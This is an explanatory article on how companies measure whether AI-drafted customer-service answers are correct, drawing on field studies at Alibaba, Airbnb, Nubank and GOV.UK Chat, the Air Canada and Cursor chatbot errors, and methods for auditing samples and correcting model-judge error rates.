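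A high score could help more, since so many of the lost answers were right suggestions that caseworkers rejected. But its effect may be limited, because the recruiters still overruled the system despite its stated accuracy of more than 99%. That figure described the system as a whole, and a score for each draft might work better if it separates right drafts from wrong ones.

A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes is easy to add, but the earlier research that Gosciak and colleagues cite found little evidence that such general warnings work. They may also make people doubt accurate information, which would make things worse for staff who already reject too many right suggestions.

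A company could ask staff to write down their own answer before they see the AI's draft. Neither the caseworkers nor the recruiters had to do this, so their results are only indirect evidence of what it might achieve. On easy questions, 75% of the caseworkers' unaided answers were right, so about three-quarters of wrong suggestions would contradict a right answer the caseworker had already written. On hard questions, only about a fifth would. Writing an answer first would therefore help staff keep right answers they already know, but it would do little for the questions on which they need an assistant. Staff might also reject even more right suggestions because they had already committed to an answer.

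It also removes most of the time saved, because staff have to work out every answer themselves. The headphones shop could reserve it for refunds above a certain amount, or use it on a few questions a week to track how often its staff are right without help (C in the break-even formula). Without that figure, the shop can't tell whether an assistant that is right 80% of the time improves its most experienced staff's answers or makes them worse.

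## What reaches customers in live deployments

In experiments, researchers can count the mistakes caseworkers and recruiters make because every question has a known right answer. In a live service, nobody grades most replies, so field studies rely on what companies already record, such as how long a chat lasts, how the customer rates it and whether the customer comes back with the same problem. Of these, repeat contact comes closest to testing whether the answer worked.

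### Alibaba's test of suggested answers

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a four-week test on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, that began on 23 January 2024. The 5,940 service staff in the test all had less than a year in the job and handled about 2.56 million chats. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on its Qwen language models, and the other 3,045 worked without it.

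Customers reached these staff after Taobao's chatbot failed to resolve their problem, which was usually about a refund. At the start of the chat, the assistant wrote two short lines for the staff member, one naming the problem and one proposing a next step. Staff could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

On an average day, a staff member with the assistant sent an unedited suggestion in 21.9% of chats and an edited suggestion in 7.0%. Counted per chat, the figures were lower, at 17.1% and 4.4%, because suggestions were less common on days when staff handled more chats. About 18% of staff never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, staff sent more suggestions unedited, while the share they edited barely changed. They may have learned that the suggestions were usually good, or they may have stopped reading them closely.

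In a survey five months later, 67% of 834 staff said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, which is when they have the least time to check it. But in the logs, a given staff member used suggestions slightly less often when they had more chats open.

Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the customer's issue by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and shortened chats overall by 1.1%, or about six seconds. Ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, though customers rated only 15% of chats. The share of chats followed by repeat contact within three days, 38%, did not change.

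These averages include staff who rarely used the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimated that using it in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points but still have no effect on repeat contact. They attribute the lack of effect on repeat contact to Alibaba's rules on what staff may offer customers, which stayed the same. The assistant helped staff find and word an offer sooner but didn't change what they could offer.

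### How much repeat contact can reveal

The margin of error on the effect of access is about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the test would have detected a large increase in repeat contact. At Alibaba, staff with the assistant used a suggestion in 215 of every 1,000 chats. If a tenth of those suggestions were wrong, about 21 customers would get a wrong answer. If half of these customers came back within three days because of it, repeat contact would rise by about one point, which the test would have detected. If only one in ten did, it would rise by 0.2 points, which the test would probably have missed.

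Repeat contact would also stay level if the assistant prevented as many mistakes as it caused, even though some customers would be getting wrong answers they would not have got without it.

A wrong answer about a return may take more than three days to come to light. If the headphones shop wrongly tells a customer that she can return her opened headphones, she posts them, and the shop may refuse the refund a week later, so her complaint falls outside the three days. If the shop wrongly tells her that she can't return a faulty pair, she may never contact the shop again, and the case counts as a success. Meanwhile, a customer who got the right answer may contact the shop again the next day to ask where the refund is. Repeat contact is therefore a better sign that a problem is still open than that an answer was wrong.

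### Whether the suggestions were right

The Alibaba study did not measure whether the suggestions were accurate. Its closest measure was whether their topic matched the chat's. Software used keywords to sort each suggestion into one of five categories, such as refund or repair, and the researchers compared this with the category the staff member recorded at the end of the chat. If the staff member recorded a refund, "You can return the headphones" and "You can't return the headphones" would both count as matches.

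Even by this loose test, staff were not very selective. They used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that didn't. Together with the overall rate of use, these figures imply that about two-thirds of all suggestions matched, and that nearly a third of the ones staff used did not. Many of the mismatches were probably harmless, because they include suggestions that fit no category and, on a customer's later visits, stock phrases such as "How may I help you?". Still, staff used matching and mismatched suggestions at similar rates, much as the caseworkers tended to agree with a suggestion whether or not it was right.

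Staff took six to eight seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion. That is long enough to notice that one is about the wrong order, but hardly long enough to open and read a policy page.

Customers also supplied less evidence when staff used the assistant. They wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. If staff used it every time, customers would send an estimated 0.10 fewer pictures per chat, compared with an average of 0.89. Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that customers had less work to do, but it could also mean that staff settled on an answer before they had seen everything relevant. For example, a photo of a broken seal would show the headphones shop that the box had been opened, but a customer who gets a quick "yes" has no reason to send one.

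### Lower quality among the best-rated staff

The gain varied widely among staff. The researchers divided them into five groups by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the test. The table shows the estimated effect of access to the assistant on each group, and the unadjusted change in ratings among staff who had it.

| Earlier ratings | Chats in which staff used a suggestion | Estimated effect on rating | Unadjusted change in rating | Estimated effect on repeat contact |
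|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | +0.80 | 0.0 points |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | +0.26 | −0.1 points |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | −0.16 | +0.9 points |

Among the best-rated staff, ratings fell and repeat contact rose. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these staff worked. Staff at Taobao handle two or three chats at once, and when the best-rated ones used suggestions, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. The delays came later in the chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which may mean customers had lost patience or the chat had ended too soon.

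The researchers looked for overreliance and found little sign of it. The best-rated staff used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest-rated, were about as selective, and took about as long to decide. But selectivity was measured with the same comparison of topics, which can't show whether staff sent wrong answers on the right topic. The researchers call the evidence for disruption suggestive.

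A more basic concern is that the group results may reflect regression to the mean. Ratings vary from month to month, and staff who land in the top group have often had a lucky month. Their ratings will tend to fall afterwards, and those of the bottom group will tend to rise, even if nothing else changes. Comparing each group with staff in the same group who had no assistant would remove this effect. The paper's tables list adjustments for each staff member and each day, but none for how each group's ratings would have changed without the assistant.

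The estimated effects closely follow the unadjusted changes. They also imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest group's average rating by 2.1 points, from 2.2 to 4.3, above the best group's 4.0 before the test. Two lines of text at the start of a chat are unlikely to have such a large effect. The other staff's ratings, broken down by group, would settle the question. Without them, the overall results are much better supported than the claim that the assistant harmed the best staff.

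### Technical support at a software company

A second large study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 support staff at a company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Most worked in the Philippines. Their chats averaged about 40 minutes, compared with under eight at Taobao, and they spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

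The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which was further trained on past chats, with extra weight on chats handled by the best staff. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, and 1,636 staff had it at some point. Apart from a pilot with about 50 people, managers decided who got it and when. The researchers therefore compared how people's results changed as they gained access at different times, which gives weaker evidence than a randomised test.

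Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, nearly all because they finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction stayed about the same. An alternative analysis, based on when the first person in each team got access, found a larger and statistically significant rise in the share resolved. The assistant may therefore have improved the answers a little at this company, as well as speeding them up.

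The assistant helped new staff most. Those in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour with it, while those with more than a year's experience did not improve. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. This fits the caseworkers' results, in which suggestions helped most on questions people couldn't answer alone.

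Staff followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions, either by copying them or by typing something very similar. Half of the monthly averages for individual staff were between 23% and 50%. Issues resolved per hour rose about 25% among staff who followed the most suggestions in their first month, and 10% among those who followed the fewest. The suggestions may not have caused this difference, since people who find a tool useful are also likely to use it more.

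Staff, including the most skilled, followed more suggestions as the months passed. The most skilled staff's resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted these staff or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The second explanation is overreliance, which the Alibaba researchers reject for their own best staff. The two services differ enough that both groups could be right. Regression to the mean could also have contributed to the declines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no strong sign of it in issues resolved per hour, but that check doesn't cover the two quality measures that fell.

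The assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, so it had the least to offer on the rarest problems, where staff presumably needed the most help. In normal periods, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions, though lack of data was not the only reason. The assistant shortened chats on the two most common topics by about 10%, on moderately rare topics by 14%, and on the rarest by 11%.

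Withholding drafts when there is too little data on a subject is a simple threshold that uses the amount of data instead of a confidence score. It protects customers from guesses about unfamiliar subjects but not from outdated answers, because past chats may contain thousands of answers based on a rule that has just changed.

Staff also learned from the suggestions. When technical faults took the assistant offline, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. Staff could presumably learn wrong rules in the same way and keep applying them after the knowledge base was corrected, so they would need to be told about the correction too.

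Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to staff makes incorrect replies less likely to reach customers. That is plausible, but their main results don't include how many suggestions were wrong or how many of the wrong ones staff caught.

### A third experiment, on customers' mood

Zhang and Narayandas's *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026) reports another randomised experiment in which staff received AI-written suggestions. As Ni and colleagues summarise it, staff replied faster and customers' messages became more positive, because the replies were more empathetic, more informative and more focused on a solution. The effect depended on what the customer wanted and whether they had dealt with a chatbot before. Suggestions worked poorly when staff had to put right an earlier failure by the company.

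Customers' mood during a chat is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. A customer told "Yes, within 30 days, and return postage is free" will probably sound delighted even if this is wrong. A company that judged its assistant by mood alone could reward wrong answers that please customers.

### When the AI system answers first and staff step in later

In August 2024, Alibaba tested a different arrangement, in which an AI system answered some customers directly while staff supervised. The test is therefore evidence about late correction, not about suggested answers. It covered 647 staff and 680,676 chats over 17 days (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Alibaba randomly gave 302 of the staff the new system, which could handle only standardised problems. These made up 5.8% of all chats.

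A staff member took over about two-thirds of the chats that the AI system started. Software called in some of them because the request went beyond what the AI system could do or the customer sounded frustrated, and others stepped in on their own judgement. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. For this comparison, they counted repeat contact over seven days.

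| How the AI system's part ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond its abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Staff member stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

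(Wang and colleagues report the changes in duration on a logarithmic scale, where the fall in the last row is 64.6. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

When the problem was technical, staff could fix it. The chat took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, and they were no more likely to return. In one transcript, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI system replied that it had verified the refund and found no issue. A staff member then took over, found that the missing amount was a service fee the customer hadn't claimed, and refunded it.

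Takeovers helped much less once the customer was frustrated. Software usually flagged frustration late in the chat. Staff who took over after a frustration flag sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. Wang and colleagues think staff make less effort when a chat seems beyond rescue. Pay may also matter, because staff usually earned a bonus for quality but seem to have been paid only by volume for these standardised chats.

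The comparison probably exaggerates the damage from stepping in late. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, among other things, so the frustrated customers' chats began like those in the comparison group. But many customers in the comparison group never became frustrated. Some of the 0.93-point difference therefore exists because frustrated customers give low ratings regardless of who helps them or when.

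The randomised part of the test avoids this problem. Across all the standardised chats, ratings fell by 0.41 points among staff who had the AI system. Repeat contact rose by an estimated 2.3 points, which could be chance, although a second analysis by the hour found a similar, statistically significant rise. Staff with the AI system got slightly better ratings on their other chats, apparently because they had more attention to spare.

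Nobody counted wrong answers in this test either. Its main lesson for a service desk is that staff can correct a mistake in a suggested answer before the customer reads it, but only if they check the suggestion before sending it.

### Air Canada and Cursor

The two best-known cases of wrong answers from company AI systems both involve automated replies to customers, not suggestions to staff.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow passengers to apply after they had travelled. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

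In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), both sides accepted that Moffatt had been talking to an automated system, so no employee was involved in the conversation. The tribunal didn't explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning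 is simple enough to apply elsewhere.

The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed it, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The link also made the mistake easy for a service desk to catch, since a grounding check against the linked page or a staff member who opened it should have flagged the answer.

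Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had a similar problem in April 2025. Some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites, and some users said they were cancelling.

Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on both sites. He wrote that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot" and that the company used AI-assisted replies as a first filter for support emails. This suggests that nobody at Cursor read the reply before it went out, though he didn't say so outright. He also said the company would label AI replies in future. The user had little reason to doubt that a person was stating company policy, because the reply carried a human name.

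This answer would have been harder for a checker to judge than Air Canada's. No page confirmed the one-device rule, but perhaps no page ruled it out either. A checker would have to treat missing evidence as a reason to block the reply, and in the tests of decision models, some were poor at recognising when no source fits. An experienced staff member would probably have known that the rule didn't exist.

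### Why mistakes that staff pass on stay hidden

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a customer suffering because a staff member passed on a wrong AI suggestion. But it almost certainly happens. Staff at Alibaba sent suggestions unedited in about one chat in six, and it is very unlikely that all of those suggestions were right.

Customers can't see whether an AI suggested the answer they receive. At the headphones shop, the reply about free postage would arrive under a staff member's name, and the customer wouldn't see the AI's draft. If the customer complained, a second staff member would probably apologise for a colleague's mistake and refund the postage. The complaint would then be recorded as the colleague's error. Weeks later, the colleague may not remember whether they or the AI wrote the sentence.

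Whether a wrong answer attracts publicity also depends on whether customers know it came from an AI. The Cursor story spread because users discovered that "Sam" was an AI system. Few people would bother to post about a human agent who gave them the wrong returns policy, because that is an everyday annoyance.

A legal claim wouldn't necessarily reveal that an answer came from AI either. A company is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work, so a customer who relied on a wrong answer doesn't need to prove that software wrote it. The company has little reason to mention this, because blaming its own AI assistant would be unlikely to help its defence. Most disputes are also too small to reach a court or tribunal.

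Staff may be blamed for wrong suggestions. If the company records only who sent a reply, a wrong suggestion lowers the quality score of the person who trusted it, and a manager may send them for training when the fault is in the knowledge base. Someone who rejects a correct suggestion and writes a wrong answer is marked down in the same way, although the two errors need different remedies.

The company can tell these cases apart if it keeps the AI's draft with the reply that staff sent. Alibaba's logs recorded whether staff sent each suggestion unedited, edited it or ignored it. The headphones shop could link the same kind of record to refunds it later refused and complaints it upheld. It could then see which of its wrong answers began as AI suggestions, including those that came to light more than three days later.

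## Measuring accuracy after launch

Refused refunds and upheld complaints reveal only the wrong answers that somebody disputes. To estimate the share of all its answers that are wrong, a company needs people who know the rules to check a sample of answers. Most companies already have figures that are easier to collect, such as how often staff send a suggestion unchanged, but these can be misleading.

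### Why the easy measures mislead

Counting unedited suggestions as successes can rank a wrong draft above a right one. If the headphones shop's assistant correctly drafts "Only if they are faulty" and a staff member adds a greeting, the log records an edit. It would have recorded a success if the assistant had wrongly drafted "Yes, within 30 days" and the staff member had sent that unchanged.

Asking staff whether they used a draft helps only a little. In Airbnb's trial, staff marked whether they had adopted a draft, and reviewers found that these marks matched the replies staff sent only 77.5% of the time. Some staff rejected a draft because of its formatting but used the same formatting in their own replies.

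Staff also prefer some drafts for reasons other than accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the drafts that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citations matched the staff's own choice of sources less often.

Customers may be satisfied with answers that are wrong. In a 2023 pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for the public, just under 65% of surveyed users were satisfied, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Experts who checked a sample of answers found accuracy fell short of what the site needed. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. In a later pilot, 64% were satisfied, even though the developers report that accuracy rose greatly over the project. The surveys were small (157 and 45 people), but their satisfaction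 scores showed no sign of that rise.

Repeat contact, which did not change in Alibaba's trial, misses customers who never discover that an answer was wrong.

### How to run an audit

Software should pick a random sample from all the questions for which the assistant wrote a draft, whether or not staff saw the draft. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings can't replace this sample, because they contain mostly errors that somebody noticed. For each sampled question, the company needs the date, the draft, the passages and records behind it, and the reply that staff sent. It can then measure the assistant's accuracy from the drafts and use the replies to check what customers were told.

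Hiding the source of each answer can help keep reviews fair, because reviewers who know that an AI system wrote an answer may search harder for faults or may defer to it. Software can remove names and formatting, and mix in replies that staff wrote without a suggestion. Those replies also provide a baseline, since T-Tech's records showed that staff make unsupported claims too. The comparison is fair only if both groups of replies cover similar questions.

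**Label correctness and grounding separately.** Reviewers should judge correctness first, using the customer's record and the rules in force on the day of the reply. Only then should they see the passages that the assistant received. The two labels together suggest where the fault lies:

| Draft about the opened headphones | Grounded | Correct | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, within 30 days", from last year's policy | Yes | No | Outdated page |
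| "Return postage is free", which is true but on no retrieved page | No | Yes | Missing page or poor search |
| "Yes, within 60 days", which is in no policy | No | No | Fabrication by the model |

Reviewers also need a way to label how serious an error is and to mark answers that are true but misleading. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* gives an example of the latter. Asked whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, GOV.UK Chat says no. This is right, but tax starts on the next penny, so the answer could mislead somebody who wants to know when deductions begin.

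**At least part of the sample should have two reviewers**, because a single reviewer can make an assistant look much better than it is. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people labelled 80 simulated conversations with a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, without seeing any automated scores. They agreed on 72, but much of this agreement would have happened by chance because most conversations had no defect. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. One reviewer flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

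**Take extra samples of rare topics where mistakes are costly.** If the shop's assistant writes 10,000 drafts a month and 500 are about opened goods, a random sample of 500 would include only about 25 of those. The shop could audit 200 drafts about opened goods and 300 about everything else:

| Topic | Drafts in the month | Audited | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong drafts in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
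| Opened goods | 500 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 100 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 285 |

The overall error rate is (100 + 285) ÷ 10,000, or 3.9%. Dividing the 49 errors by the 500 audited drafts would overstate it at 9.8%, because opened goods make up 40% of the audit but only 5% of the work. Zhao and colleagues propose a similar correction for a future version of Airbnb's system that would ask staff for more feedback on uncertain cases.

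**Accuracy of withheld answers.** At the shop's threshold of 0.90, about 63% of the withheld drafts were correct, so a sample of 50 should contain about 31 correct drafts. If it contains 45, the shop is probably withholding too much. Reviewers should also read what staff sent instead, because withholding a correct draft does the most harm when the staff member then gives a wrong answer.

### When the sample contains no serious error

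If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. This is the same 3 ÷ n rule that determines how many checks a vetted answer needs.

If reviewers find no serious errors in a sample of 300 answers, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1%, which still allows 100 serious errors a month among 10,000 answers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 answers without finding a serious error. If they find one in the sample of 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they miss half, the limit after finding none in 300 answers is about 2%.

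### Correcting a model judge's count

A model judge can read every answer, but the share it flags is not the error rate, because it misses some errors and flags some sound answers. Suppose a judge flags 12% of answers, catches 80% of errors and clears 95% of sound answers. If e is the true error rate, then:

0.12 = 0.80e + 0.05(1 − e)

e = (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 = 9.3%

Of 1,000 answers, about 93 are wrong, and the judge flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 correct ones, for a total of 120 flags. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

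*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the judge's error rates have to come from answers that people have marked. If only a few answers are marked, the result is very uncertain. For example, if the 95% comes from 200 sound answers, of which the judge cleared 190, the true value is plausibly between 91% and 97%. Even if the 80% were exact, the error rate of the answers could then be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

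The weaker the judge, the more an error in the flag rate changes the corrected estimate. The formula's denominator, here 0.75, is the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. A one-point error in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.3 points when J is 0.75, but by five points when J is 0.2. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with any corrected figure.

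A correction cannot recover the true error rate from a judge that flags nothing, because with a flag rate of zero the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. The automatic quality gate on the ordering chatbot, for example, flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, although human review of them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge model behind that gate wrote a note about a suspected bug. But the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of these notes reached it. The judge also had no category for mistakes with the customer's basket or the order confirmation, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about them under "brand voice". Zhang and colleagues studied only one chatbot, which their own company runs, but another company could easily make the same mistake in connecting its judge to its gate. A service desk can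 test for this by giving its judge a dozen drafts with known errors and checking that the flags appear in the monthly figures.

### Airbnb's labels from live work

In Airbnb's 2025 pilot, 40 staff labelled more than 5,000 cases while serving customers, about 11 a day each. For each case, they recorded which of two drafts they preferred, whether they adopted it and why, whether the sources behind it were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Each of the four steps typically took one to two minutes. Zhao and colleagues report that these staff stayed about as productive as those who did no labelling.

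The company trained its models on the earliest 90% of the data and tested them on the latest 10%. The table compares the old models with models trained on the live labels and with models trained on labels made afterwards in spreadsheets and similar tools.

| Measure | Old models | Trained on offline labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
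| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Staff judged response correctness, which covers factual accuracy and adherence to policy. If the score is a simple share of answers, the share with a fault fell from 14.9% to 11.8%, or by about a fifth. More than half of that gain also appeared with the offline labels. The test set may have been small too, and if it had about 500 answers, a tenth of the cases, the three-point difference could be due to chance. Both scores describe drafts on stored cases, so they don't measure how many wrong answers reached customers.

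Citation overlap compares the sources that the model cited (M) with those that a person cited (H):

overlap = number of sources in both M and H ÷ number of sources in either

If the model cites a and b, and the person cites a, c and d, they share one source out of four, so the overlap is 0.25. A score of 0.134 looks low beside a correctness of 0.882, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the gap. The formula probably accounts for much of it, because every source that only the model or only the person cites lowers the score. A model that cites eight sources, including the only one the person chose, scores 0.125. Different pages can also support the same answer. If the headphones draft cites the audio page and the reviewer cites the general returns policy, the overlap is zero even when both pages state the rule correctly.

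Search errors probably also contributed to the low overlap. Even after training, only 41% of the top eight documents were relevant, and the first 75 results included 71% of the relevant documents. The low overlap therefore doesn't mean that 87% of citations were wrong. The overlap is more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant than for judging either alone.

### Nubank's tuned judges

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, uses AI models as judges to test its customer-service systems. These systems answer customers directly, without a staff member checking the reply first. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in most detail for questions about card deliveries.

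Each AI judge answers one narrow question, such as whether the reply was concise. Three analysts who knew the bank's procedures gave each example a yes-or-no label and a written reason, and the majority label was used. Software then tuned each judge's instructions by using a stronger model to generate new wording from the judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons, and keeping the versions that worked best. The researchers held back 30% of the examples for the final test.

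| What the judge checks | Always giving the commonest answer | Handwritten instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of the customer's input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Check of card delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Tuning helped in every case. With handwritten instructions, the judge that verified customers' input did worse than always giving the most common answer, which a company would discover only by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. That test had only about 27 examples, so the tuned judge beat this baseline by only about three examples. Even after tuning, the judge of delivery data got more than a quarter of its examples wrong. If it is equally good at spotting passes and failures, its J is only 0.46, and any error in its flag rate more than doubles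 in the corrected estimate.

The framework requires a minimum level of agreement among people before anyone relies on a judge, but the kappas in the paper measure agreement between models. On card reissues, tuning raised the agreement between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version from 0 to 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. This shows that the tuned instructions were clear enough for different models to apply in the same way, but not that the models were right.

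Gupta and colleagues also found that versions with fewer failures in these tests got higher satisfaction scores from customers. This is good evidence that the tests measure something customers care about, but it isn't good evidence that the answers were right.

### GOV.UK Chat's rise from 76% to 90%

GOV.UK Chat also answers the public directly. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on the site. Many of the answers rated inaccurate dealt with only part of a question. In the two pilots, the team reviewed answers to 1,084 questions from the website and 1,338 from the app.

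According to the system's official record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, model judges score factual precision, factual recall, relevance and groundedness, while people assess accuracy and completeness. Factual recall accounts for omitted facts, which a grounding check tends to miss.

The team credits both its own work and better underlying models for the improvement, so the 14-point gain doesn't measure the effect of any single change. The 90% also isn't comparable with Airbnb's 0.882, which was measured against a different standard and on different questions.

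The 90% accuracy figure also excludes unanswered questions. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

An average can also hide expensive mistakes. Soon after the chatbot launched in May 2026, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked it whether a pay rise from £99,000 would affect tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, it replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, although people lose eligibility at a £100,000 threshold. A few examples chosen by a critic don't disprove the 90% figure, but they are a good reason to audit tax questions separately.

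### When to audit again

An accuracy figure applies only to the version of the assistant, the mix of questions and the rules it was measured with. A threshold based on that figure goes out of date when the figure does. At the headphones shop's threshold of 0.90, 38 of 1,000 drafts were wrong but still shown to staff. If a new policy makes another 20 of the shown drafts wrong, that share rises from 3.8% to 5.8%, above the shop's limit of 5%.

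A grounding check won't detect that a policy change has made an answer outdated if the knowledge base still has the old page, so the policy change itself should trigger an audit. Test sets need updating at the same time. GOV.UK Chat's developers test it on questions paired with ideal answers, but the pages it draws on change daily, so those answers can become wrong.

Asking the AI every day about rules that often change can give an early warning of wrong answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. A service desk could run a few dozen of its own questions each morning and have somebody read any answer that changes, and any that should have changed but didn't.

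New products bring questions that the last audit didn't include. A change in the mix of familiar questions is easier to handle if the shop has audited topics separately, because it can estimate the new error rate before reading any new drafts. For example, the error rate might be 20% for drafts about opened goods and 3% for the rest. If opened goods then rise from 5% to 15% of drafts after Christmas, the expected overall error rate is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 3%, or about 5.6%.

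A new model can change both the assistant's errors and the judge's ability to catch them. In Fiedler's tests on biology exam questions, the same judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same judge error rates for both models can make the worse model look better. Suppose the shop changes its drafting model and the flag rate falls from 12% to 10%. With the judge's old error rates, the estimated share of wrong answers falls from 9.3% to 6.7%. But if the judge catches only half of the new model's errors, the true share is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.50 − 0.05), or 11.1%, up from 9.3% with the old model.

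Nubank runs its full set of tests before it changes models. When it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model, unlike the old one, looked up customer data before replying only when instructed to. After the team added that instruction, GPT-5 did better on every test except conciseness.

| Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|
| A policy or price changes | Drafts on that topic from the day the new rule applies |
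| A new product goes on sale | Shown and withheld drafts about it |
| The drafting model, its instructions or the search settings change | A new random sample, the judge's error rates, and the confidence scores, which may need recalibration |
| The judge or its instructions change | The old and new judges on the same marked drafts |
| The share of flagged, edited or withheld drafts moves outside its usual range | A random sample from the weeks affected |
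| Three months pass without any of these | A routine random sample |

The usual range depends on the number of drafts. With 1,000 drafts a week and an average flag rate of 12%, the weekly rate will usually vary between 10% and 14% by chance, so a rate of 16% needs a response but 13% does not.

Most of these audits can be small. After a change to the audio policy, the shop could read 60 new drafts about opened headphones. If all 60 are right, the error rate on that topic is below about 5%. At two minutes a draft, the check takes one person two hours.
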